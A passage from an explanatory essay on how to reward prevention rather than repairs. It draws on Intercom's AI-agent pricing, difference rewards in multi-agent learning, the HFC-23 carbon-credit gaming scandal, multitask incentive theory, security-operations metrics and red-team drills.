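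This is one client's reading of a small sample, so it is weak evidence of Fin's usual accuracy. The dispute that followed is more informative. Intercom had announced that it would not charge for a conversation if one of the client's staff replied after Fin. It then withdrew this as a mistake and said that it waives the charge only if the customer asks for help. Staff who step in have probably noticed a problem, but Intercom can't easily rule out that they did so to avoid the charge.

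Zendesk, a competitor, waits up to 72 hours and has a second AI model read the conversation before it charges. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* objects that neither silence nor an automated check distinguishes a satisfied shopper from one who has gone to another store. That seems slightly too strong, since a second model could catch a plainly wrong answer, though not one that looked sensible but failed when the customer tried it.

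On 12 March 2026 Intercom replaced resolutions with a broader category, *outcomes*. It now also charges when Fin follows a procedure that the client designed to end with a handover to a person (Intercom, *Understanding Fin outcomes*). For instance, Fin might collect the details of a disputed payment and leave the decision to a member of staff. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that this work saves staff time and that some clients' policies require a person to be involved.

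That is reasonable, and clients choose which procedures end this way. But Intercom can now earn $0.99 before anybody has solved the customer's problem. It also charges $0.99 when Fin disqualifies a potential buyer under a client's criteria, and $9.99 when it qualifies one. An outcome now means that Fin did what it was set up to do, which is easier to verify than a solved problem but further from what the customer wanted.

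### Questions that never arise

Intercom earns nothing when a customer has no need to ask a question. Suppose an online shop receives 3,000 questions a month about where a parcel is. Fin resolves 67 per cent of them, the average rate Intercom reports across its clients, and the shop's staff answer the rest at an assumed cost of $5 each. Each month, the shop pays Intercom about $1,990 and spends $4,950 on staff. If the shop adds a clear tracking link to its confirmation emails and the questions stop, Intercom loses the $1,990.

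Defenders of this pricing can reply that prevention saves the shop both that money and the staff costs, about $6,940 a month in total, and that the shop controls the emails. Intercom doesn't need its own reason to prevent the questions if the shop already has one.

The reply works well as long as the client can see what is going wrong and has the power to change it. The shop can read Fin's conversations, so it can learn that customers keep asking about parcels. But Intercom hopes that Fin will eventually handle a customer's whole experience with a company. If Fin also wrote the confirmation emails, Intercom could prevent the same questions it earns money from answering. A contract could still pay Intercom for better emails, but it would have to do so through something other than a price per resolution.

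Cheap repair also gives the client less reason to prevent problems. Before the shop bought Fin, its staff answered all 3,000 questions a month, at a cost of $15,000. A better tracking system costing $10,000 a month would have been worth buying. With Fin, the same system would save only $6,940 a month, less than it costs, so the shop is better off leaving the problem alone. This may be a sensible business decision, but 3,000 people a month still have to ask where their parcels are, and the shop's accounts don't include the time this takes them.

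### When event-based pay is safe

Paying for remedies works best when the person paid has no influence over how often harm occurs. Salvors don't cause storms, and most bug hunters don't write Google's code. The arrangement would become dangerous if a Google engineer could plant a flaw for a friend to report. It is also a poor way to pay the team that runs a website, because the team influences how often the site fails.

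Someone else must also have the job of prevention and secure funding to do it. Google employs engineers to review code before release, and ships have crews to maintain them, so outside rescuers add protection without replacing that work. But a company that pays for bounties by cutting its code reviews will probably receive more reports, and could mistake them for better security.

The owner also has to check that repairs last. Intercom's deduction partly covers this, but only when the customer returns to the same conversation. If the customer telephones the shop instead, the charge stands. A website owner could hold back half of a contractor's fee for a month and pay it only if the same fault has not returned. Part of the fee would then depend on the condition of the site, but watching for one known fault is much easier than measuring the absence of every possible harm. Waiting longer would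 catch more bad repairs, but it would also hold the contractor responsible for changes other people had since made to the site.

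## The case for paying for the difference from what would have happened

The arbitrator who refused the Scottish salvors a bonus, because the oil would probably have done no harm, was asking what would have happened without them. People who hold the third position would ask this about all protective work. In their view neither a good condition nor a visible repair earns credit by itself, because a site can stay up through luck and a repairer may have caused the fault. The owner should pay only for the agent's contribution:

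counterfactual credit = actual outcome − baseline.

Suppose a team protects a website through a year of constant attacks. The site works for 340 days, but would have worked for only 240 without the team. Another team does nothing in a quiet year, and its site works for 360 days, as it would have anyway. Counting harm-free days ranks the idle team first. Counterfactual credit subtracts the days each site would have worked anyway, so the idle team gets 360 − 360 = 0 and the team that fought off attacks gets 340 − 240 = 100. A team that lost 30 days of the quiet year by breaking and repairing its own site would get 330 − 360 = −30, however many repairs it made.

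If the team can't affect the baseline, subtracting it doesn't change what the team should do. Each extra good day is still worth one point, and the baseline drops out of every comparison, just as the starting state did in the telescoping sums. Subtracting the baseline makes the credit fairer between teams that faced different dangers. But the owner now has to get two numbers right, and any error in the baseline makes the credit wrong by the same amount. If the unattended site would really have worked for 260 days, the owner has overpaid the preventer by a quarter, and a team that contributed ten days would appear to have contributed thirty.

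### Difference rewards

Programmers who train many agents to work together face the same problem. If every agent receives the whole team's score, an idle one profits from the others' work, and a useful one can hardly tell that its own work mattered. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a reward they named "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees his town as it would have been without him. The usual name now is a *difference reward*. If z is the record of what every agent did and G(z) is the team's score, agent i receives

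Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with agent i's part replaced by a fixed default).

One test of the difference reward used 168 simulated customers, each of whom picks one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. In one version, a night with x customers is worth x·e^(−x/6) points, which is highest when x is six. Six customers produce 2.21 points and seven produce 2.18. If customers share a night's points equally, the seventh has a reason to come because they still get 0.31. If the default is staying at home, the seventh customer's difference reward is 2.18 − 2.21, or −0.03.

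Since everyone has to pick a night, the best arrangement sends six people to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh. Equal shares make everyone prefer the emptiest night, which pushes attendance towards 24 a night and the weekly total towards 3.1 points instead of 13.2. Over 50 runs, customers with difference rewards reached the best result on average, followed by those who received the whole bar's score and then those on equal shares.

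Wolpert and colleagues count it as a strength that the calculation needs no model of how the system changes over time. The designer edits one agent's part of the record, leaves the rest alone and applies G to the result. That works in the bar, where removing one customer doesn't change the others' choices for that evening. It fails for prevention. Suppose the record shows that an engineer replaced a disk in March and that the site worked all year. If the designer changes the engineer's part to "did nothing", the rest of the record still shows a working site, so the difference is zero. To give the engineer any credit, the designer must use a model of disks to work out that the old one would have failed in, say, May. Wolpert and colleagues say that their guarantee lapses when an agent's actions affect the later states of others, which is the only way prevention can work. The survey *From Reasoning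 to Agentic* (2026) notes that difference rewards require rerunning the environment or approximating it with a model.

Someone must also choose the default action. Staying at home is a natural default for a customer, but it's less clear what an engineer on duty does by default. A method called COMA uses an average instead of a single default action. As *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (2020) explains, it takes the result of the agent's action and subtracts the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each, while holding the other agents' actions fixed. A separate learned model, the critic, predicts these results. If the critic predicts 98 good days when an agent replaces a disk and 80 when it waits, and the agent replaces disks a quarter of the time, the average is 84.5. Replacing then gets a credit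 of 13.5 and waiting gets −4.5. This is a useful signal for training, but it would be strange as a wage, because an agent that always replaced disks would have a baseline of 98 and a credit of zero.

It is unusually easy to test what would have happened otherwise in teams of language-model agents. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that a team's written record can contain everything needed to restart it, so a trainer can go back to one message, replace it and let the work run on to a new score. The computing required grows with the length of the record and the number of messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Replaying a run of 200 messages once from each message would take about as much computing as 100 complete runs. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits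 agents for the difference they make, to stop them free-riding, and reduces the computing needed by taking its baselines, where possible, from text the system has already generated.

### Where a baseline can come from

The owner can't observe how the year would have gone without the team, so the baseline has to be estimated. The simplest estimate is the site's own past. If the site lost 20 days a year before the team arrived and loses 5 now, the team gets credit for 15. This method needs only old records, but it credits or blames the team for any change in the number of attacks. A team that knows in advance which year will set the baseline can raise it by letting that year go badly. And if the owner updates the baseline annually, the team's success lowers next year's baseline to 5, so the same good work earns nothing.

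The owner could instead compare the site with similar ones that the team doesn't look after, much as people compare driverless cars with human drivers, or as Wang and colleagues compared Google's bug bounty programmes. A wave of attacks that hits every site then largely cancels out of the comparison. But the owner has to find comparable sites and get honest records from them, and the team may suggest sites it knows to be badly run, or accept contracts only for sites that are safer than they look. The team also loses credit if it publishes a patch and the comparison sites install it, because its own contribution then seems smaller. Thomas described the same effect among late starters on Y2K repairs.

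Random assignment prevents the team from choosing its own comparison sites. An owner with 40 sites could toss a coin for each and have the team protect only those that come up heads. This leaves about 20 sites unprotected, and with so few sites the groups may still differ by chance. The team could also neglect or damage the unprotected sites if it has access to them, and a filter that turns attackers away may send them to neighboring sites.

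Modeling what would happen without prevention doesn't require leaving any site unprotected, and it can cover a danger that arises only once. It takes data and expert time to estimate how often disks of a given age fail, how many attacks will arrive and how long an unattended site stays down. The result also depends on the assumptions. A team that supplies its own assumptions has an incentive to overestimate the losses that would occur without prevention.

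The credit a project earns can depend more on the choice of baseline than on the work done. Nitric acid plants emit nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, and some European plants earned carbon credits for cutting it. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, report that one Swedish plant's baseline was its own past emissions of 9.84 kilograms per tonne of acid. Another Swedish plant used an international default, adjusted to 4.5, and Finnish plants at first used 2.5, a figure from European regulations. If all of them cut emissions to 1 kilogram per tonne, the first Swedish plant would get credit for 8.84 kilograms per tonne and a Finnish plant for 1.5.

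Past measurements also depend on their timing. A plant forms more nitrous oxide as its catalyst ages, and one Bulgarian project measured for only a few days instead of a full production run. An operator could inflate such a baseline by measuring near the end of the run. Even so, Kollmuss and colleagues judged that the nitric acid projects had probably delivered real reductions. They could not say the same of any of the other five large project types they examined in detail.

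### A waste gas worth more than the product

Refrigerant factories show what can happen when the payee's own behaviour helps set the baseline. Factories that make HCFC-22, a coolant and raw material for plastics, also produce a little HFC-23 as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism gave factories in developing countries a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. They could sell the credit to a polluter in a richer country, which could then emit an extra tonne. A credit for gas that would never have existed without the credits therefore raised total emissions.

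Burning HFC-23 is cheap. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) estimate in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that the equipment costs about $13.6 million, plus $35,000 a year to run. One large Chinese project was expected to earn 10.4 million credits a year, worth $104 million at $10 each, although the Chinese government taxed the proceeds at 65 per cent. At a plant where waste HFC-23 amounted to 3 per cent of refrigerant output, each tonne of refrigerant earned 351 credits, worth $3,510 before tax. The price of the refrigerant in China fell to 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, or roughly $1,150 at the time.

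United Nations officials based each plant's baseline on its past production. They had foreseen that plants might make extra HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it. The CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001* describes two caps. A plant could claim credits on no more refrigerant than it had made in its highest-producing year from 2000 to 2004. Its *waste ratio*, the HFC-23 it produced as a percentage of its refrigerant, counted only up to its lowest annual figure in those years, or 3 per cent if that was lower. Plants built later couldn't claim credits.

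But Munnings and colleagues point out that the scheme for this gas became public in 2003, so managers had time to raise output before the baseline period ended. Fourteen of the 19 plants had their highest output in the last year of the period, but demand was also growing, so this proves little by itself.

### How the plants responded

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's submission to the UN, analysed 163 monitoring reports from these projects. Before the scheme, waste ratios had ranged from 1.64 to 5.44 per cent and often varied widely from year to year. Once plants could earn credits, most kept their ratios at or just above the cap, since a lower ratio would have lost them money. One Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit for credits, then cut production or shut down, and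 started again on 1 May, when the next crediting year began.

The most informative evidence comes from two plants whose waste ratios fell after they used up their credits early and kept running. At one of them, the ratio averaged 1.1 per cent over five months, with output at its usual level, while the rules allowed it to claim for 1.64 per cent. If 1.1 per cent is what it would have managed without the scheme, about a third of its credits were for gas it need not have made. Comparing a plant with itself is a good design because the machinery stays the same while the incentive goes away, but this evidence covers only two plants.

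The climate researcher Lambert Schneider reached similar conclusions in a 2011 article, and Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, calls his evidence compelling. The UN's experts were more cautious. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues*, from November 2010, the allegations were correct for particular plants, but others did the opposite, and a plant that stopped at its limit might have been doing its annual maintenance. The panel couldn't tell which plants had received too many credits, but it recommended changing the rules. According to the campaign group EIA (2010), the World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the existing rules.

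The UN board suspended the crediting method in 2010 (CDM Watch, 2011), and a later version cut the cap on the waste ratio to 1 per cent. In 2011, the European Commission barred companies in the European carbon market from using HFC-23 credits from 2013, apart from a short transition, partly because of the risk that the credits were encouraging factories to make more refrigerant (*Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011*).

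### Russia removes the caps

Two Russian factories earned credits under a sister scheme, Joint Implementation, which left most of the supervision to the host country. Both made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), an even more potent greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. Their projects originally followed the UN method, with its caps. In June 2011 they switched to a calculation without caps and backdated it to January 2010.

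Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared the factories' waste before and after they could earn credits by producing more of it. They found, as Kollmuss and colleagues summarise, that waste at the two original projects rose to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011, mostly because the factories produced more waste per unit of output, not because output rose. Waste also rose far above past levels at another SF₆ project at one of the factories, which never had caps. That project produced 16.9 per cent as much waste SF₆ as useful SF₆ between 2008 and 2010, against 2 per cent before it could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the factories received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79 per cent of all those issued for the periods without caps.

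The study had no comparison group, but a rise in demand for refrigerant would not explain why making each tonne suddenly produced more waste. Kollmuss told reporters that the timing could not prove fraud (quoted in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*). The companies did not respond to questions from the journal Nature.

Some of the extra waste may have existed only on paper. In certain periods the factories reported burning more HFC-23 than they had made. They also claimed to have cut SF₆ emissions by 93 to 199 tonnes a year, although Russia's national inventory for 2000 to 2007 never showed emissions above 53 tonnes a year. The credits were excessive whether or not the extra waste was real. Without caps, the baseline was in effect whatever waste a factory reported, so the scheme paid for each tonne burned and made extra waste profitable.

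### Did the errors cancel out?

Munnings and colleagues accept that the UN rules gave plants an incentive to inflate their credits, but doubt that the Chinese and Mexican projects raised emissions overall. Baselines stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew, so without the scheme a plant might have emitted more than its baseline. Burning that surplus earned it no credits. The researchers projected what 12 plants would have emitted from 2006 to 2013 without the scheme and compared this with the credits. The figures below, in tonnes of HFC-23, are for the case they consider closest to the real scheme.

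| Assumed emissions without the scheme | Credits for no real cut | Cuts that earned no credit | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They think the intermediate projection is about right and conclude that the errors roughly cancelled. But its growth rate came from a single industry expert, and the other two projections lead to opposite conclusions. All three also start from each plant's emissions in 2002 and apply the same growth rates to every plant. They therefore don't test whether a particular plant would have lowered its waste ratio, as the one at 1.1 per cent did. Even if the errors cancelled in total, that would not excuse a plant that kept its ratio high to protect its income.

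Credited plants' extra output reduced waste if they took business from dirtier factories outside the scheme, but added waste if they took it from cleaner ones. Atmospheric measurements have not settled which happened. Carbon Market Watch's *REV0186* (2010) reports that one research team's estimate of global emissions implied a waste ratio of 3.7 per cent at the outside factories, while another team's implied 2.86 per cent.

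### A known baseline may not be enough

Calel argues that officials might overpay even if they knew the true baseline. For example, a company could build a factory that emits 100 units of waste, or 10 with an incinerator. If it didn't build the factory, it would invest in a business that emits 2. The factory is profitable only with credits, so officials would like to announce that it will get none. But once the factory is running, it will emit 100 units if officials refuse credits and 10 if they grant them, so they grant them. The company foresees this and builds the factory. Emissions are then 10 instead of 2, and the company receives credits for cutting 90.

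The officials in this story correctly worked out what would have happened without the incinerator, but they should have worked out what would have happened without the scheme. Excluding new factories blocked the simplest version of the trick, but an existing plant could still do much the same by raising its output up to its cap.

### Keeping the baseline out of reach

Counterfactual credit is the most accurate of the payments considered so far when the baseline is sound and the payee can't alter it. Both conditions hold when a programmer can replay a simulation, but both may fail when a regulator relies on a factory's own records.

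One remedy is to set the baseline from years that ended before anyone knew about the payment, and another is to set it so low that gaming it is pointless. Carbon Market Watch proposed crediting HFC-23 only up to a waste ratio of 0.2 per cent, far below what any plant had achieved. Plants would then earn nothing for extra waste. At $1 a credit, burning the gas would still have been worthwhile for plants that already had the equipment.

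That works because burning HFC-23 costs so little. But the most thorough method of cutting nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants costs an average of €3.18 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. If credits sold for €5 and a cautious baseline recognised only half the reduction, a plant would earn €2.50 for each tonne it really cut, so a plant with average costs would have no financial reason to act. A regulator who lowers the baseline to deter cheats therefore also loses some honest prevention, and no longer pays anyone for their actual contribution.

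Calel suggests paying for the incinerators directly, as do Munnings and colleagues. Nobody would then have to prove how much harm the work had averted, as with the daily rates that replaced the salvors' environmental bonus. If the payment covered only the equipment and its running costs, a factory would gain nothing by making more waste. But somebody would have to find the money, which had previously come from selling credits to polluters.

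## The case for drills and judgement in place of reported counts

An incinerator is an easy precaution to pay for because an inspector can see it and everyone knows what it does. Much of the work that keeps a website running produces nothing as visible. For example, an engineer might review a colleague's change, spot a problem and ask for another version. The owner can't count the outages that such reviews prevent, and an engineer who gets a large bonus for countable work may stop doing them.

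People who hold the fourth position would therefore give little or no extra reward for what they can count. They would inspect precautions, stage tests to see how the agent copes with trouble, and ask someone who understands the work to judge the rest.

### A worker with two tasks

Many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure what their staff produce, which long puzzled economists. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) pointed out that most jobs involve several tasks, and that paying for one draws attention away from the others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, and factory workers paid by the piece may neglect their machines.

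Suppose an engineer divides the week between repairs, which the owner can count, and prevention, which the owner can't. Each repair takes an hour and is worth $50 to the owner, while an hour of prevention is worth $80. On a plain salary the engineer does some of each. A bonus for each repair leads the engineer to do more repairs, partly by working longer and partly by doing less prevention. If the engineer doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes

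best bonus per repair = value of a repair − k × value of an hour of prevention,

where k is the number of hours of prevention lost for each extra repair.

If repairs take no time from prevention, k is 0 and the owner should pay the full $50. If each extra repair takes half an hour from prevention, the best bonus falls to $50 − $40 = $10. If it takes three quarters of an hour, the formula gives −$10, so in theory the owner should charge the engineer $10 for each repair. The engineer could avoid the charge by leaving repairs out of the log, so the owner does best to pay no bonus, even though repairs are valuable and easy to count. When the number of repairs also depends on luck, a bonus makes the engineer's income uncertain. An engineer who dislikes that uncertainty needs compensation for it, which makes a bonus even less attractive to the owner.

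But k can be negative. An engineer who has fixed the same fault three times may work out how to prevent a fourth. If each repair led to an extra quarter of an hour of prevention, the best bonus would be $70, more than the repair is worth. The case for weak rewards therefore depends on the two tasks competing for the engineer's time, and an owner would have to watch the work to find out whether they do.

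Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who cares only about total hours. An engineer like this will happily work 40 hours for a salary, however they are divided. The owner asks for 25 hours of prevention and gets them. If the owner then adds a bonus of one cent per repair, an hour of repair pays slightly more than an hour of prevention, and the engineer switches entirely to repairs. If the site is worthless without any prevention, the best repair bonus is zero, even for an engineer who doesn't mind risk.

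A weak reward isn't necessarily safe. But most real engineers take some pride in their work or get bored with repairs, so few would abandon prevention for a cent, and a small bonus probably does little damage in their case.

The argument also assumes that the engineer would do some prevention without extra pay. Otherwise, there is no prevention to lose, and the owner might as well pay for repairs. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider only pay that rises by the same amount with each repair, which leaves out schemes such as a bonus that the engineer forfeits after a serious outage. The example doesn't include faults that the engineer causes, but accounting for them would strengthen the case for a low bonus.

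Some ordinary contracts fit the theory. Home renovations often run late, yet their contracts seldom include a payment for finishing on time, whereas commercial building contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check the quality of the work, so a builder can't easily finish sooner by doing worse work. They acknowledge that the reason may instead be that homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify any deadline. Examples like this make the theory plausible but hardly test it.

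### Dividing the job and paying for precautions

An owner who wants to keep a strong reward for repairs can give repair and prevention to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other should get the rest, even if the two are equally able. The repairer then has no prevention work to neglect, and the preventer earns a salary. Ships and salvors already divide the work roughly this way. But the repairer, who learns where faults come from, has no financial reason to tell the preventer.

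Another solution is to let the worker own the thing that needs care. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who ruins the kitchen to sell more burgers this month bears the loss later, so a strong reward for sales is less dangerous. This is close to scoring the condition of the world, but it requires an asset the worker can own and sell, and an engineer can't easily own the security of a hospital's records.

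The owner can also pay for precautions directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom borrow an example from the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz, who saw value in a government subsidy for home fire extinguishers. Households with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent or fight fires. Officials can verify that a household bought an extinguisher by checking the receipt, even though they can't watch how carefully people cook.

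An extinguisher is useless if it's empty or blocked by boxes, so someone should inspect it from time to time. A subsidy for extinguishers also gives nothing to a household that does more for its safety in another way, such as replacing old wiring.

### What ticket counts encourage

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice for computer security in *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)* (2022). A *security operations centre* is a team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions. The NCSC explains that the main goal of security is to prevent attacks, and that this team limits the damage from those that get through. Event-based targets might seem to suit a team whose main job is response.

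Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks they do harm even there. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* describes his 2026 blog post, which argues that counting the tickets analysts process, or timing how fast they close them, encourages analysts to dismiss alerts as false alarms without investigating.

Suppose 200 alerts arrive and one is real. An analyst who spends a minute on each and marks them all as false finishes in under three and a half hours and is right 99.5 per cent of the time. One who spends 15 minutes on each needs 50 hours. The first analyst does better on both measures but misses the only intruder. This is worse than neglected prevention, because the analyst gets credit for a remedy that never took place.

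Counting the detection rules analysts write encourages them to write many poor ones, which produce more false alarms for their colleagues to dismiss. Measuring the volume of logs (computers' records of their activity) has a similar fault. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*, another account of Chismon's post, adds that collecting too much may shorten the time an organisation can keep the useful records.

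Chismon's conclusion that having no metrics is better than having bad ones is expert advice, not an experimental result, but it agrees with the multitask model. A ticket target gives analysts a reason to rush that they wouldn't otherwise have. Chismon accepts that a manager may want to track tickets from week to week, and that a sudden rise might reveal a faulty rule. But he advises managers not to report such figures outside the team, and perhaps not even to the analysts.

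Chismon would report only whether the team detects and responds to attacks in good time, usually expressed as *time to detect* and *time to respond*. Real attacks provide too little evidence of this, because an organisation's other defences should stop nearly all of them before they get inside. That evidence is also misleading, because an attack that nobody notices has no detection time. A team that spots two intruders in ten minutes each and misses a third still averages ten minutes. He therefore recommends simulated attacks.

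Even good response times should be read alongside another measure. A team that disconnected every computer at the first alert would respond in seconds, but nobody in the organisation could work. In *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)*, the research firm Forrester rejects the idea of a single best measure and recommends reading related ones together. Chismon's advice is similar in practice, because he also wants teams to set firm limits on the rate of false alarms when they decide whether to adopt a detection rule.

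### Creating a known harm on demand

In a drill, testers stage an attack, so they know when it began and what the defenders should have noticed. They can time the response without waiting for a real intruder, and a missed attack counts as a failure instead of being left out of the average response time. Defenders can't improve their result by causing faults, because testers score only their response to the staged attack. No one needs to estimate how many attacks would have occurred that year.

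Security specialists call this *red teaming* when the testers work in secret, as real attackers would, and *purple teaming* when they work openly with the defenders. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of two red-team tests it had run at the same time. Starks (2026) describes both tests in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*.

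At a government organisation, the testers sent deceptive emails from an internal address, took over several computers and spread to sensitive business systems. They got into the security staff's email and watched alerts about their own activity arrive and go unanswered. Thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe, had obscured the real ones. At a water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security team isolated their computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

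The testers used nearly identical methods at both organisations, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, so the difference probably reflects the defenders more than the attack. A count of known breaches would have missed this difference. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the government organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterwards. Until then, its record would have looked as clean as a well-defended organisation's.

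These two organisations asked to be tested, so their results don't show whether water utilities generally defend themselves better than government bodies.

### What drills miss

The same tests gave much less information about prevention. Employees at both organisations fell for the emails, and neither organisation could cancel stolen access tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in. CISA's testers eventually took full control of both networks, but at the water utility they got that far only after staff who knew about the exercise gave them a computer with the access they would have had if nobody had caught them. The defenders caught the testers again when they reached a computer guarding the network that runs the plant.

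A drill starts with an attack, so it can miss some of the best prevention, which happens earlier. If the utility had shut down an old, insecure server the year before, the testers would still have sent their emails, and their report would have had no reason to mention the server. The NCSC's *Adversary simulation* does include prevention among the abilities that such exercises test, and testers learn something about it when they find a way in blocked. The Swedish nuclear operator that set its clocks forward to 2000 could test prevention more directly because it knew exactly which hazard was coming and could reproduce it, whereas intruders can choose a route the testers did not try.

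Inspecting precautions fills part of this gap. For example, Chismon suggests tracking the share of relevant computers that send the right logs, which an inspector could check by picking ten machines at random.

Defenders who know the date of a test can also prepare for it instead of the threat, by putting their best people on duty and investigating every alert that day. To avoid this, CISA begins its longer SILENTSHIELD assessments without notice and measures how long an intruder could stay in the network. The testers meet with the defenders only later to discuss what went wrong. Secrecy takes time, though, and Help Net Security reports Chismon's view that purple teaming is often better value because the testers can spend that time trying more routes. An owner who wants an accurate measurement has more reason to pay for secrecy than one who mainly wants to train the staff.

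A large bonus for good drill results would make this kind of preparation worse. Analysts would study the testers' habits and neglect threats that the testers never imitate, which is another case of the multitask problem. Drills probably work best when little money depends on them.

Testers can't stage an attack that nobody has imagined. *Hypothesis-led threat hunting*, Chismon's favourite activity for analysts, has some of the same weakness, because the analysts start with a theory about how an intruder might operate and then search the logs for signs of it. They often find nothing, but they learn more about the technique and may propose a new alert or a way to harden the system. They would get no credit for this if they were judged by the number of intruders they found.

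Chismon tells organisations worried about their metrics that a credible red or purple team will give them "proof either way", which seems too strong. A failed drill shows a weakness, but a team that passes on a weekday morning may still miss an unfamiliar attack on a holiday night.

### Favouritism and outsiders

Judgement without numbers can be unfair, because a manager who doesn't have to produce figures can give a friend the best rating. A board or an insurer will struggle to tell whether the friend deserved it. Chismon recognises part of this difficulty, noting that organisations often choose measures because people who aren't security specialists can understand them.

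Drills partly meet this objection. A board member who has never seen a log can understand that a team isolated three computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and those times came from an exercise that outsiders designed. People who hold the fourth position can accept numbers from such outsiders, but they have to choose the testers carefully, because a firm that hopes for repeat business may go easy on the team that recommends it. The NCSC runs a scheme to vet firms that offer these tests, though vetting a firm's competence wouldn't remove that temptation.

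Counts also do not prevent favouritism. A manager who hands out tickets can give a friend the easy ones, then point to the friend's excellent closing times. This favouritism may be harder to challenge than an openly personal judgement, because the figures look impartial.

For the remaining judgement, Chismon suggests looking at how thoroughly analysts have documented the attackers they face, how well they know the organisation's systems and what training they have completed. Written evidence gives an analyst something to cite in an appeal, and a second reviewer could read the notes without knowing who wrote them. But analysts can collect certificates or mark reports as read as easily as they can close tickets. The reviewer has to read the notes and ask questions about them, which takes hours from someone who understands the work, and in a small organisation the analyst may be the only person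 who does.

Keeping the bonus small also limits what a manager's favourite can gain, although favouritism can still affect promotions. However, flat pay gives a lazy analyst little reason to improve. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for it rests on the assumption that people will do a fair amount of useful work without a bonus. If they won't, their employer will need to supervise them more closely or hire different staff.

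## Whether organisations and voters leave prevention unrewarded

The case for flat pay assumes that people will do a fair amount of prevention without a bonus, but many companies and governments seem to do far less than would be worthwhile. People may not want prevention enough to pay for it, or they may want it but not notice when they get it. Others may want it and be able to notice it, but be too busy with repairs to do any. The remedy depends on the reason. A bonus for prevention won't help an engineer who has no spare hours, and publicising prevention won't win votes if voters don't want it.

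### How repairs crowd out prevention

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, carried out over a decade, of companies in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals and oil. Most had tried to improve how they worked, often with methods that had succeeded elsewhere, but achieved little. The title comes from an engineer at a car company, but the paper's explanation for these poor results has more to do with time than with credit.

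In Repenning and Sterman's model, a team's output is the time it spends working multiplied by its *capability*, or how much each hour of work yields. Capability grows when people spend time on improvement, such as maintaining machines or tracing the cause of a defect. Without that work, it erodes because machines wear out and procedures go out of date. Improvement raises capability after a delay, which ranges from a few months for a simple machine to several years for complex processes such as product development.

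A manager whose team misses its target can ask people to work more or to spend more time on improvement. More work brings results immediately. At first the extra hours come out of breaks and evenings, but when these run out, people cut the time they spend on improvement. Output still rises, because capability doesn't fall at once. Some months later it does fall, the team misses its target by more than before, and the manager asks for still more work, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*. The same loop can also help a team, since a team with fewer breakdowns has more time to prevent the next one.

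An invented example shows why the delay matters. Two identical teams each spend 30 hours a week on production and 10 on improvement. Each hour of production yields one unit, so each team makes 30 units a week. Capability erodes by 10 per cent a month, and the 10 hours of improvement a week just offset this loss. One team's manager now moves six hours a week from improvement to production, and the other team's manager moves six hours the other way. If the gain in capability is proportional to the hours of improvement, weekly output changes as follows.

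| Months after the change | 4 hours of improvement | 10 hours (no change) | 16 hours of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 30.1 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| 6 | 25.9 | 30.0 | 30.7 |
| 12 | 20.5 | 30.0 | 34.3 |
| Eventually | 14.4 | 30.0 | 38.4 |

After three months the manager who cut improvement is still ahead, so a company that awards bonuses every quarter would reward the wrong manager. The company scores how well the factory is running, not how many repairs are made, but it still discourages prevention because it measures too soon. Scoring the condition of the world therefore favours prevention only if the scoring period is long enough for prevention to improve the score.

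### Why managers blame the workers

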